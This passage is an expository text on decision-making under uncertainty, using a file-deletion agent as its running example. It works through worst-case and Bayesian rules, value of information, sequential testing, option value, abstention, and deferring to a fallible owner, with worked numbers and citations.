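Suppose the agent plans to move the files under either label and then reads "shared". If the labels are always right, the excluded case is a temporary directory labelled "temporary". It has probability 0.9 and would have earned 6, so $b=5.4$. If the labels are always wrong, the excluded case is a shared directory labelled "temporary", which has probability 0.1 and would have lost 5, so $b=-0.5$. (The theory scales utilities to lie between 0 and 1, which would not change the ranking here.)

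| Action after reading "shared" | Labels always right | Labels always wrong | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | −4.6 | 8.5 | −4.6 |
| Move | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Leave | 5.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The scores change linearly with $q$, so the lowest score is always in one of these columns. The agent moves the files, as it planned. Each score is the value of the whole policy under one of the original priors, so the update can't reverse the agent's preferences.

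The agent must know what it would have done after the other label. Two agents with the same priors and evidence can therefore hold different updated sets because their policies differ after the label they didn't see. Someone who thinks a choice should depend only on what can still happen will find this odd. An averaging agent never needs this information because, with a single prior, $b$ adds the same amount to every action's score.

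Infra-Bayesianism also weakens realizability, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, point out that an exact description of the physical world would be far too complex for an agent that is part of it. Their agent considers many hypotheses, each of which assigns a closed, convex set of distributions over results to every action. A hypothesis counts as true if the actual distribution is always in the set for the action taken. Within those sets, the distribution can vary arbitrarily, even in response to the agent's earlier actions.

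In one example, a household robot can predict how objects move but can only narrow down what people will do. Its hypothesis can be true without fully describing anyone's behavior. The same idea helps with the fair coin that confused an agent who considered only coins with a 60% or 40% chance of heads. A hypothesis that allows any chance between 40% and 60% is true of the fair coin, even though it doesn't list that coin separately.

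Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the more precise ones are more useful. At the fork, "anything may happen" is always true but guarantees nothing. "The left-hand action leads to the good state at least 90% of the time" guarantees a lot if it is true. Appel and Kosoy measure regret against the best return that a true hypothesis guarantees. For a hypothesis $M$ and $T$ rounds,

$$\text{Regret}=\max_{\theta\ \text{consistent with}\ M}\Big(T\max_a\min_{\mu\in M(a)}\mathbb E_\mu[r]\;-\;\mathbb E_\theta\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big)$$

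where $\theta$ is the environment's behavior, $M(a)$ the set of distributions for action $a$, and $r$ the reward. An agent with low regret on every hypothesis must eventually do about as well as the most favorable true one guarantees. This answers the complaint that the worst-case criterion is indifferent to learning: an agent that always tossed a coin at the fork would have high regret if the 90% hypothesis were true.

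Their algorithm learns through a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the market's odds are the agent's current predictions. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays constant. If the predictions kept conflicting with a true hypothesis, its bettor would keep winning and eventually hold more than the total wealth, which is impossible. With 1,000 hypotheses and a 5% chance of failure, this limits the total prediction error, measured by squared distance from the true hypothesis, to about 10.6 over any number of rounds.

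But a prediction can be consistent with a true hypothesis and still be too high. Suppose the hypothesis is that an action earns at least 0.7, and the action always earns 0.8. A prediction of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis, but the agent always earns less than predicted. Appel and Kosoy therefore add a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever the market overestimates rewards.

For robust Markov decision processes with repeated episodes, they prove that regret grows no faster than

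$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

apart from constant and logarithmic factors. $H$ is the length of an episode, $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $T$ is the number of episodes. The best earlier bound grew with $T^{2/3}$. To halve the average regret per episode, the agent now needs about four times as many episodes instead of eight.

The theorem assumes that an episode's guaranteed total reward is at most 1, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1 per episode. With 10 states, 3 actions and 10 steps, this still takes about 300,000 episodes, even ignoring the omitted factors. The algorithm is also computationally inefficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one can achieve similar regret.

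The bound doesn't protect an agent from a disaster during learning either, because it limits the total shortfall over many episodes that each start afresh, and a single bad episode hardly affects that total. The theorem also requires at least one hypothesis to be true, so its guarantee doesn't apply if someone uses the directory in a way that violates all of them.

### Caution that shrinks with uncertainty

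Designers could also make an agent cautious at first and less cautious as it learns. *Quantifying Risk Under Evolving Uncertainty* (Ganguly and Křetínský, 2026) proposes such a method, called RATTL (Risk-Adversarial Total-Reward Learning). The agent keeps an ordinary Bayesian belief $b$ over a finite list of hidden environment types. It averages their transition probabilities to get a central estimate $\bar P_b$, then guards against every distribution within a certain distance of that estimate.

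The size of that distance depends on the *entropy* of the belief, $\mathcal H(b)=-\sum_z b(z)\ln b(z)$, which is zero when the agent is certain of one type and highest when all types are equally probable. The set is

$$\mathcal U(b\mid s,a)=\{Q:\;W_1(Q,\bar P_b(\cdot\mid s,a))\le\beta\,\mathcal H(b)\}$$

where $\beta$ sets the overall level of caution. The *Wasserstein distance* $W_1$ is the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another, counting the probability moved times how far it moves between states. The agent's values then satisfy

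$$V(s,b)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\min_{Q\in\mathcal U(b\mid s,a)}\sum_{s'}Q(s')\,V(s',b')\Big]$$

where $b'$ is the belief after Bayes' rule has taken account of the move to $s'$.

Ganguly and Křetínský chose the Wasserstein distance because it allows for distributions that give some probability to a disaster the central estimate rules out. In a test with five states, the estimate gave the disaster zero probability and the action a value of 57.5. Guarding against distributions within a Wasserstein distance of 0.25 lowered the value to −345. With the same radius, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common alternative, lowered it only to −3.4, because it excludes any distribution that gives probability to an outcome the estimate rules out.

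When the only possible outcomes are a good state and a disaster, RATTL's worst case is exactly a conditional value-at-risk, the average over the worst part of the distribution. If the estimated chance of disaster is 5% and the worst case adds another 5 percentage points, the agent values the action at its average over the worst half of cases. As entropy falls, the part being averaged grows towards the whole distribution, and the agent approaches plain averaging.

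Under assumptions that include reaching a final state within a limited time, Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the value lies between two others:

$$V_{\text{maximin}}(s,b)\;\le\;V(s,b)\;\le\;\sum_z b(z)\,V_{\text{BR}}(s,z)$$

The upper value is what an agent would expect if it were about to learn the true type and could then act optimally. The lower value comes from the same method with the distance fixed at its maximum, $\beta$ times the logarithm of the number of types. It still uses the belief to set the central estimate, so despite its name it isn't the worst value over the listed types. These are bounds on a calculated value, and Ganguly and Křetínský say they don't guarantee how the agent behaves when it runs.

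Their worked example is a bridge. Sprinting costs 1 point and reaches the goal, worth 100, if conditions are benign, but leads to a fall worth −1,000 if they are adversarial. Crawling costs 20 points and always reaches the goal. With $\beta=1$, a distance of 1 between the goal and the fall, and a probability $\alpha$ that conditions are benign, the agent calculates

$$Q(\text{sprint})=-1001+1100\,\max(0,\alpha-\mathcal H),\qquad Q(\text{crawl})=80-1100\,\mathcal H$$

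The agent switches from crawling to sprinting at $\alpha=1081/1100$, or about 0.983. An agent that simply averages gets $-1001+1100\alpha$ for sprinting and 80 for crawling, so it switches at exactly the same point, although Ganguly and Křetínský present the first agent as one that holds back until it is confident.

| $\alpha$ | RATTL: sprint | RATTL: crawl | Average: sprint | Average: crawl | Choice of both |
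|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −1001 | −682.5 | −451 | 80 | Crawl |
| 0.85 | −531.0 | −385.0 | −66 | 80 | Crawl |
| 0.99 | 26.4 | 18.4 | 88 | 80 | Sprint |

The extra caution changes the calculated values but never the choice. Near the switch, both actions receive the same penalty of $1100\,\mathcal H$, so it cancels when they are compared. Crawling is penalized even though it reaches the goal in both of the agent's possible worlds. At $\alpha=0.5$, crawling is certain to earn 80, but its calculated value under RATTL is −682.5.

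Ganguly and Křetínský note that $\beta$ doesn't affect the switch here because the penalties are equal, but that it would if ambiguity differed between the risky and safe actions. Suppose the penalty applied only to actions whose results differ between the types. Crawling would then keep its value of 80, and the agent would wait until $\alpha$ was about 0.998 before sprinting. That agent would be more cautious than one that averages, but it would lose some protection against disasters that none of the listed types allows.

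The bridge example also leaves out how the agent learns. Crawling has the same result in both types, so it gives the agent no evidence about the conditions, and any change in the agent's belief must come from something else. Ganguly and Křetínský prove that the agent's value approaches that of an agent who knows the true type, but only if it keeps taking actions whose results differ between the types. They have not yet tested the method at scale.

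Entropy is also an imperfect measure of how much an agent doesn't know. At $p=0.1$, the belief over "temporary" and "shared" has an entropy of about 0.33. Splitting "shared" into ten equally probable owners raises the entropy to about 0.56, so the agent becomes more cautious even though it has learned nothing. An agent can also become nearly certain of a false type because the true one isn't on its list. Its belief then has almost no entropy, so it acts with almost no caution.

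## Waiting for more evidence

An agent unsure of its situation can often find out more before it acts. It might check who owns the files, or wait a day to see whether anyone opens them. The *value of information* is the gain in expected utility from seeing a piece of evidence before choosing.

At $p=0.03$ an averaging agent deletes the files, with an expected utility of 6.7. If it can first run a check that always shows whether the directory is shared, it deletes the contents of temporary directories and leaves shared ones alone, for an expected utility of $0.97\times10+0.03\times0=9.7$. The check is worth 3.0 because it removes a 3% chance of losing 100.

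A check that is right 90% of the time in either world is worth less:

| Result of the check | Probability | New $p$ | Best action | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Temporary" | 0.876 | 0.003 | Delete | 9.62 |
| "Shared" | 0.124 | 0.218 | Move | 3.60 |

The average over the two results is about 8.88, so this check is worth about 2.18. Evidence has value only if some result would change what the agent does, so a check that was right only 57% of the time would be worth nothing. Even the result "shared" would leave $p$ just below the threshold of 4/99, and the agent would delete the files either way.

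### Good's theorem

The philosopher A. J. Ayer asked why a person should collect more evidence before acting if their probabilities are already correct relative to the evidence they have. The statistician I. J. Good answered in *On the Principle of Total Evidence* (1967) by proving that free evidence never lowers expected utility.

The proof takes one line. Let $e$ stand for the possible results of looking:

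$$\max_a\sum_e P(e)\sum_w P(w\mid e)\,u(a,w)\;\le\;\sum_e P(e)\,\max_a\sum_w P(w\mid e)\,u(a,w)$$

The left side is the expected utility of the best action chosen now, split up by the result the agent would have seen. On the right, the agent chooses after seeing the result and can choose a different action for each one. It could still choose the same action every time, so its expected utility can't be lower. The two sides are equal only when a single action is best after every result.

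The theorem has several premises:

- The agent updates by Bayes' rule and will maximize expected utility afterwards.
- Looking costs nothing, including time, and every action remains available.
- Looking changes neither the true world nor the utilities of the actions.
- The decision to look is not itself evidence about what the agent will find.

Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher who died in 1930, proved this result before Good did, in a note published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds another early version of the argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

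The theorem also holds when evidence is uncertain. An agent that glimpses a label in poor light may become only 70% confident that it reads "shared". Richard Jeffrey devised a rule for updating on such evidence, and Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proves that free evidence never lowers expected utility under that rule.

The last premise on the list fails in a variant of Newcomb's problem discussed by the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz. You can take a closed box alone or take it along with a small prize beside it. A reliable predictor has put a large prize in the box only if it foresaw that you would take the box alone. You may look inside first, but if you did, you would then take the small prize too. Suppose you are convinced that you will take only the box, without looking. You then think the box is probably full, and Good's formula uses that probability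 to calculate the value of looking. But looking would suggest that the predictor had foreseen you taking both and left the box empty. The formula therefore overstates the value of looking for someone who treats her own choices as evidence in this way.

A more ordinary limitation is that the theorem uses the agent's own probabilities, which may be wrong. Suppose 10% of directories are shared and the agent knows this, but it believes a check is right 90% of the time when it is right only half the time. Without the check, the agent moves the files and gets 4.9 points on average. With it, the agent deletes the files whenever the result is "temporary" and moves them otherwise, which averages 1.95. Using the check therefore lowers the agent's average by almost 3 points per directory, even though the check is free.

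### What the other rules would pay

The largest fee an agent would accept for the perfect check depends heavily on its decision rule. If the fee is $c$, the agent ends up with $10-c$ in the temporary world and $-c$ in the shared one.

| Rule | Without the check | With the check | Highest fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, $p=0.03$ | 6.7 | $9.7-c$ | 3.0 |
| Maxmin expected utility, $p$ from 0.01 to 0.20 | 3.8 | $8-c$ | 4.2 |
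| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 5 | $c$ | 5 |
| Maximin | 0 | $-c$ | 0 |

An agent following maximin, the most cautious rule in the table, would not pay any fee for a check that would remove all the risk. The agent already avoids the harm by leaving the files alone. The check could only help it gain something if the directory is temporary, and maximin gives no weight to that gain. If the directory turned out to be shared, the agent would have lost the fee.

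The pessimistic Bayesian agent wouldn't pay at $p=0.03$ either. With $\beta=0.95$ it thinks there is nothing to find out, and with $\beta=0.98$ it reasons like a maximin agent.

An agent using minimax regret would give up the most for the check because it acts as if it had no idea which world was likelier. If it may choose at random between actions, its largest expected regret without the check falls to 50/11, so it would give up only about 4.5. An averaging agent would give up at most the same amount, which it reaches at $p=6/11$, where it is indifferent between moving and leaving.

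An agent with a set of priors may pay 4.2 for a perfect check but refuse a free, imperfect one, because unreliable labels can cause dilation. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that Good's theorem doesn't extend to imprecise beliefs under the plausible decision rules for them.

### When to stop looking

When checks are imperfect, an agent has to decide how many to run. Suppose it starts at $p=0.30$ and can repeat a check that is right 90% of the time, with independent errors. Each "temporary" result divides the odds of sharing by nine.

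| Results so far | $p$ | Delete | Move | Best immediate action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.300 | −23.0 | 2.7 | Move |
| "Temporary" once | 0.045 | 5.0 | 5.5 | Move |
| "Temporary" twice | 0.005 | 9.4 | 5.9 | Delete |

Deleting becomes the best immediate action only after two checks agree. If the checks disagree, they cancel out and the agent's probability returns to 0.30. Reading the same faulty label twice doesn't count as two checks, because the errors would not be independent.

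An agent that looks only one check ahead can stop too early, because a first check may be worth making only if a second can follow it. At $p=0.30$, a single check raises expected utility by about 0.93. If each check also lowers utility by 1, this agent makes none. Suppose instead that it plans to leave the files if the first result is "shared" and to check again if it is "temporary". After two "temporary" results it deletes the files, and after a mixed pair it moves them. This plan has an expected utility of 5.61 before subtracting for the checks. It uses 1.66 checks on average, which leaves 3.95, compared with 2.7 for moving the files straight away.

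Abraham Wald, who also proposed maximin, developed a general stopping rule in the 1940s called the *sequential probability ratio test*. It divides the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis by its probability under the other. The agent gathers evidence until this ratio reaches an upper or lower bound. Bounds of 19 and 1/19 keep the probability of error at about 5% whichever hypothesis is true. One 90% accurate check gives a ratio of 9 and two that agree give 81, so the agent stops when one answer has two more checks in its favor than the other.

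The sequential test takes 2.4 checks on average and gives the wrong answer about 1.2% of the time. A majority vote among three checks is wrong 2.8% of the time, and a majority vote needs five checks to be more accurate than the sequential test. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates at least as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true.

The agent can decide when to stop as it goes without invalidating this test, although doing so can invalidate the coverage guarantee of a conformal set. If the directory is shared, the chance that the evidence will ever favor "temporary" by 81 to 1 is at most 1/81, however long the agent keeps looking. Unlike a conformal set, this test requires the agent to know how reliable its checks are.

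### The tiger problem

Wald's bounds come from chosen error rates. An agent that averages can instead derive its stopping point from the penalties for mistakes and observations, as in the *tiger problem* of Kaelbling and colleagues. The agent faces two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other. Opening the right door earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

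Opening a door at random has an expected utility of −45. With one step left, the agent should listen if it assigns a probability between 0.10 and 0.90 to the tiger being on the left, and otherwise open a door. The agent can't use what it hears on the last step, but listening loses it only 1 point, and it has no option of doing nothing.

With two steps left, the agent should listen first, however confident it is. If it opened a door first, the tiger would move, and the agent would have to use its last step to listen. Listening first and then opening a door loses the same single point, but the agent chooses the door with better information.

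When the problem continues indefinitely, with later rewards counting for less, the best policy is to keep listening until one side is ahead by two observations. The agent only needs to remember which side is ahead and by how much, so it doesn't have to calculate any probabilities. On average, it listens about 2.7 times per round, opens the right door 97% of the time, and scores about 4 points per round before discounting.

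If listening is right only 65% of the time, the agent has to keep listening until it has heard the tiger on one side five more times than on the other. At a lead of four, it is already 92% confident, and opening the door has an expected value of 1.5 points, compared with −1 for listening once more and then stopping. It should still listen again, because the information may keep it from opening the tiger's door. The average round takes about 15 listens and loses about 10 points before discounting, so an agent that could decline to play should do so.

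### Irreversible actions and option value

Unlike deleting files, opening a door in the tiger problem resets everything, so the agent always gets another chance. Economists have studied irreversible choices in decisions about developing wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, working independently in the same year, showed that the usual comparison of expected costs and benefits can favor an irreversible project too strongly. It leaves out the value of keeping the choice open until more is known.

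Consider a two-period version of the directory case, with no holding folder, in which the agent will know for certain by tomorrow whether the directory is shared. Deleting a temporary directory is worth 10 today but 8 tomorrow, because the disk space will have been tied up for a day. Let $p=0.05$.

| Plan | Temporary | Shared | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete today | +10 | −100 | 4.5 |
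| Delete tomorrow, whatever the agent learns | +8 | −100 | 2.6 |
| Wait, and delete tomorrow only if temporary | +8 | 0 | 7.6 |
| Never delete | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that compares deleting today only with never deleting finds a gain of 4.5 and deletes, even though waiting would gain it 7.6.

*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) divides the value of waiting into two parts. The *simple option value* is what the agent gains from being able to act tomorrow even if it learns nothing (2.6 here). The *quasi-option value* is what learning adds once the agent has decided to wait ($7.6-2.6=5.0$). Acting today is best only if its expected gain exceeds the sum of these two values. Financial economists use a different measure, associated with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck, which counts only the surplus from being able to wait ($7.6-4.5=3.1$).

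Confusing these measures can lead to a wrong decision. At $p=0.03$, deleting today is worth 6.7 and the quasi-option value is 3.0, so an agent that subtracts only the quasi-option value still finds a gain and deletes. But the simple option value is 4.76, so the total value of waiting is 7.76, which is more than the value of deleting today.

Acting now can be better than waiting, even when the action is irreversible. Deleting today beats waiting when $10-110p>8(1-p)$, which means $p<1/51$, or about 0.02. If the agent expected to learn nothing, it would delete today at any $p$ below 1/11, or about 0.09. The prospect of learning therefore makes the agent demand much stronger evidence before it deletes. For an all-or-nothing choice like this one, that prospect can never make the agent more willing to delete today. It can only raise the value of waiting, and it leaves the value of deleting today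 unchanged because nothing the agent learns can help once the files are gone.

The holding folder in the original table is attractive for a similar reason. The agent gets most of the benefit now and can still delete the files later.

### When the prospect of learning does not favor delay

Many decisions are about how much to do, and in these the prospect of learning can favor doing more of something irreversible now. Suppose a household has $12,500 to spend over three months. In the third month it must pay for a repair that will cost either nothing or $6,000, with equal probability. Its utility is the sum of the logarithms of its monthly spending, so each additional dollar spent in a month adds less utility than the one before.

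If the household learns the size of the bill only when it comes due, it should spend $2,500 in the first month. If it will learn the size at the start of the second month, it should spend about $2,724 in the first. It can't get back what it has spent, but with the earlier notice it needs a smaller reserve because it will have two months to adjust.

In 1980, Larry Epstein gave a general condition for whether the prospect of better evidence should lead an agent to choose more or less of something now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews it. Let $x$ be the amount chosen now, and $J(x,\pi)$ the best expected utility the agent can achieve later if its belief is then $\pi$. The condition depends on the slope $\partial J/\partial x$, which is the later benefit or harm from a little more $x$ now. Better evidence spreads the agent's possible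 later beliefs further apart. If the slope is concave in $\pi$, this spread lowers the average slope, so the agent should choose a smaller $x$. If the slope is convex, the agent should choose a larger one.

A firm might buy machines now and hire workers later, after it has learned the price of its product. The prospect of learning the price makes the firm buy fewer machines if workers can easily replace them, but may make it buy more if they can't.

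Narain and colleagues think economists have exaggerated the number of exceptions. They say that learning favors flexibility if it moves the first choice closer to the one that leaves the most room to adjust, which need not be the smallest investment. They find two real exceptions but describe them as special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also concludes that the effect holds more widely than people generally recognize, and that it holds if information is worth more to an agent with more flexibility. But the effect fails when people are very reluctant to accept less in one period in return for more in another.

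Waiting also gains nothing if no new evidence will arrive. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organization, makes the chance to learn a condition for applying quasi-option value, along with uncertainty and irreversibility. If the owners of a directory left years ago without keeping records, the agent will know no more next week than it does today. Sometimes the evidence comes only from acting. A doctor may have to give a small dose of a drug to learn whether a patient tolerates it, so waiting would delay both that knowledge and the treatment.

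### Harm that accrues during the wait

So far, waiting has meant paying a fee or using a little disk space, but it can do far more harm. In an earlier example, a faulty program was filling the disk, and the computer would fail by morning unless someone deleted the files. Suppose this case has probability $q$, the directory is shared with probability 0.03, and otherwise it is temporary. A perfect check will be available in the morning, but by then it will be too late to stop the program.

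Deleting now is worth 10 unless the directory is shared, so its expected utility is still 6.7. Waiting is worth

$$10(0.97-q)-101q=9.7-111q$$

Waiting is therefore better only if $111q<3$, that is, if $q$ is below about 0.027. A chance of about 2.7% of losing the computer overnight cancels out the value of a perfect check, which an agent that assumes waiting is safe would miss.

In general, an agent should wait when the expected harm from waiting is less than the value of the information it will get. If harm accrues at a steady rate $k$ per hour and the evidence takes $T$ hours to arrive, the break-even rate is

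$$k=\frac{\text{value of information}}{T}$$

A perfect check that takes six hours breaks even when harm accrues at 0.5 points per hour. A 90% check that takes two hours breaks even at about 1.09 points per hour, although its information is worth less. The quicker check is the better of the two whenever harm accrues faster than about 0.2 points per hour.

Both acting and waiting may be irreversible. A power company that installs equipment to cut its emissions can't recover the money if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which is a reason to wait. But if it waits, it can't take back what it emits in the meantime. To decide when to act, the agent has to estimate what it would irreversibly lose by acting and by waiting, and how soon it will learn something useful.

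### Delay and verification in simulations

Real agents often have to move while they are still deciding. An animal choosing between two feeding sites gets closer to one and further from the other with every step. Wang, Vladimirsky and Bizyaeva (2026), in *Optimality of delayed reward attainment under uncertainty*, calculate the best policy for an agent on a line with a known reward at one end and an uncertain reward at the other. The agent receives noisy measurements of the uncertain reward at fixed times and is penalized for both time and effort.

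They prove a limit on how many measurements can be useful. If each has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then after $j$ of them the next can raise the expected value of the better reward by at most

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{2\pi j(j+1)}}$$

The gain is largest when the two rewards look equally good, and it shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/j$. In the paper's example, where $\sigma=0.5$, waiting for another measurement costs 0.05, and reaching a reward costs at most 0.0253 if the agent commits at once. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the next measurement adds more than the difference, about 0.0247. The eighth measurement could add up to 0.0267, but the ninth could add at most 0.0235, so the agent can ignore everything after the eighth. This is only an upper limit, and the agent may well stop earlier. The theorem gives no limit if reaching a reward may cost more than waiting for the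 next measurement.

In simulations, Wang and colleagues compared agents that received one measurement with agents that could also wait for a second. In two quite different models of movement, agents delayed most often when the true rewards were close together relative to the noise and the penalty for waiting was small. In the simpler model, the total penalty for waiting for the second measurement ranged from 0.006 to 0.043, while the measurement could add at most about 0.07, so delay was worth considering at every penalty they tried.

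They then let the measurements become more accurate as the agent approached the uncertain reward. From some starting points, the best policy was to move towards the uncertain reward even though the agent's current estimate favored the known one. The agent accepted a longer journey back in exchange for a better measurement. From other starting points, the agent moved more slowly towards the known reward so that it could still turn around after the next measurement.

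An agent in doubt can keep away from a possible danger or take a closer look. *Risk-Aware Decision Policies for Agents Under Noisy Perception* (Szczecina, 2026) compares these responses in a simulated world with 50 foraging agents, 150 pieces of food and 20 stationary predators. Agents die if they touch a predator or run out of energy. They can't see directly whether something is food, so they combine a label that may be wrong with a second noisy signal.

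"Blind" agents approach anything that is more likely to be food than a predator. "Skeptical" agents approach or avoid something only when they are at least 65% confident of what it is, and otherwise step in a random direction. "Verify" agents use the same threshold, but below it they stay still and spend energy on a more accurate observation. Szczecina ran each policy 20 times at each noise level, for up to 750 steps per run.

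When at most 10% of labels were wrong, all three kinds of agent survived for about 700 steps. With 20% of labels wrong, the blind agents lasted about 650 steps, and with half of them wrong only about 200. The skeptical and verify agents declined more slowly. When predators were more likely than food to carry a wrong label, the skeptical agents did little better than the blind ones at the highest noise level. The verify agents starved more often as the noise increased, because looking takes time and energy, but on average they still lived longer and ate more than the other agents.

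Szczecina concludes that good decisions under uncertainty depend on managing risk instead of maximizing reward. The experiment doesn't support that contrast, because none of the agents took the stakes into account. A blind agent treats a meal and its own death as equally important, and a skeptical one will approach something that has a 35% chance of killing it. If a meal is worth 1 point and death loses 50, an agent that weighed each outcome by its probability would approach only when it was more than 98% sure of finding food. The predators also never chase the agents, so standing still to look is safe. Verification might have done much worse against predators that hunted.

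Checking can also reveal that an agent's model of its own actions is wrong. In *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, Fang and Ke (2025) tested a planner called InfoSeeker, which prompts a language model to run small experiments before it plans or revises a plan. In one task, the model controls a robot arm that misses every commanded position by the same hidden amount. InfoSeeker sends the arm to a few places, measures where it ends up and corrects for the error. The planners they compared it with mostly revise their plans after something goes wrong.

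With an accurate arm, InfoSeeker and the best of the other planners both succeeded every time. With the faulty arm, InfoSeeker succeeded in 80% of attempts using Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 6% for the best alternative, and in 22% using GPT-4o, compared with 12%. Both models are older, and the large gap between them suggests that the benefit depends heavily on how well a model interprets its own experiments. When InfoSeeker had to rearrange several stacks of blocks without knowing what was in its inventory, it did no better than the best alternative, and with GPT-4o it did much worse, at 26% against 50%. In all these tasks, a failed experiment only used up some of the 100 permitted steps, so the agents could test their assumptions far more freely than an agent whose experiments might delete someone's files.

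## Abstaining and handing the decision over

An agent that has run out of useful evidence may still be too unsure to act. It can *abstain*, declining to act without passing the choice to anyone, or *defer*, letting another party choose. In the directory case, abstaining leaves the files alone and yields 0 in both worlds, while deferring yields whatever the other party's choice produces, which could be +10 or −100.

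An agent can use its own beliefs and utilities to work out the value of abstaining, but to work out the value of deferring to another party, it also has to know how well that party chooses.

### Chow's rule

C. K. Chow, who studied character recognition by machines, gave the standard rule for abstaining in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a machine has to name a printed character. A right answer costs nothing, a wrong one costs 1, and declining to answer costs $c$. If the most probable answer has probability $q$, giving it has an expected cost of $1-q$. The machine should therefore abstain when

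$$1-q\ge c,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad q\le 1-c$$

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of answers and lets $c$ vary from case to case. With two possible answers and $c=0.2$, the machine abstains when the probability of the first answer is between 0.2 and 0.8. If $c$ is above 0.5, it never abstains, because the more likely of the two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5.

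The same reasoning works in the directory case, where the two mistakes are not equally bad. If the agent can only delete the files or abstain, deleting has an expected loss of $100p$ from destroying shared work, and abstaining has an expected loss of $10(1-p)$ from leaving temporary files in place. The agent should abstain when $100p>10(1-p)$, or $p>1/11$. If it can also move the files, it should abstain only when $p$ is above 6/11. Expected utility gives the same thresholds, because Chow's rule is expected utility with abstaining added to the list of actions.

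The rule therefore needs accurate probabilities. Suppose a machine with $c=0.1$ reports 95% confidence in answers that are right 80% of the time. It answers every time and loses 0.2 per case on average, twice what it would lose by abstaining. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that the rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and others found that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. But the machine doesn't always need the exact probability. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with $c=0.2$ it only needs to determine whether the probability is above 0.8, so it would give the same answer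 at 0.88 as at 0.96.

It is difficult to set a confidence threshold for when a language-model agent should stop. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone. Averaging over all steps also hid overconfidence late in a task, so a threshold chosen from average performance could let an agent continue when it should stop.

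*Uncertainty-Aware Policy-Preserving Abstractions with Abstention for One-Shot Decisions* recommends abstaining when the best action is only slightly better than the next best. This can be a very bad choice in the directory case. At $p=4/99$, deleting and moving are equally good, so the margin is zero and the agent abstains. It then leaves the files, which has an expected utility of 0, although either action has about 5.6. When the margin is small, a slight change in $p$ could reverse the choice between the two actions. That is a good reason to choose the less dangerous one, but not necessarily a good reason to abstain.

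### The price of a fallible owner

At $p=0.03$, the agent expects 6.7 from deleting the files. Suppose it can ask the directory's owner to choose between deleting and leaving. A perfect owner would be worth 9.7. A fallible one chooses wrongly with probability $e$ in either world, leaving temporary files in place or deleting shared ones, so deferring is worth

$$0.97\times10(1-e)-0.03\times100e=9.7-12.7e$$

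This is more than 6.7 only if $e$ is below $3/12.7$, or about 0.24. Even if there is no penalty for asking, an averaging agent does better to delete the files itself than to defer to an owner who is wrong a quarter of the time. If asking carries a penalty of 1, the owner must be wrong less than about 16% of the time for deferring to be better.

The agent could instead treat the owner's answer as advice and combine it with what it already believes. For example, if the owner is right 76% of the time and says "leave", the agent's $p$ rises to about 0.09, and it still moves the files.

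| Owner's error rate | Defer | Take advice | Decide alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.70 | 9.70 | 6.70 |
| 0.10 | 8.43 | 8.88 | 6.70 |
| 0.24 | 6.65 | 7.93 | 6.70 |
| 0.40 | 4.62 | 6.86 | 6.70 |

If the agent's own numbers are right, advice is never worse than deferring in this table, because the agent could always do what the owner says. But suppose the agent wrongly believes that $p$ is 0.001, and the owner is wrong 10% of the time. When the owner says "leave", the agent's $p$ rises only to about 0.009, so it deletes the files anyway. It averages 6.7 however often it asks. Deferring would average 8.43, because the agent's mistaken belief would no longer affect the decision.

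Higher stakes don't automatically favor deferring. If deleting a shared directory had a utility of −1,000, the agent acting alone would move the files and expect 5.67. Deferring would be worth $9.7-39.7e$, where $e$ is the owner's error rate, so it would be better only if the owner were wrong less than about 10% of the time. The threshold is this low because the owner has only two options, one of them very dangerous, while the agent has a third that is fairly safe.

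In practice the agent has to estimate $e$, which can vary from case to case. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, trained a robot to do this while exploring tunnels. A remote operator can help by marking a point for it to drive to. The robot learns to predict how much progress it would make alone and how much after help, and it uses these predictions in deciding whether to ask. Its training data came from 134 simulated missions, with simulated operators based on a study of 27 people.

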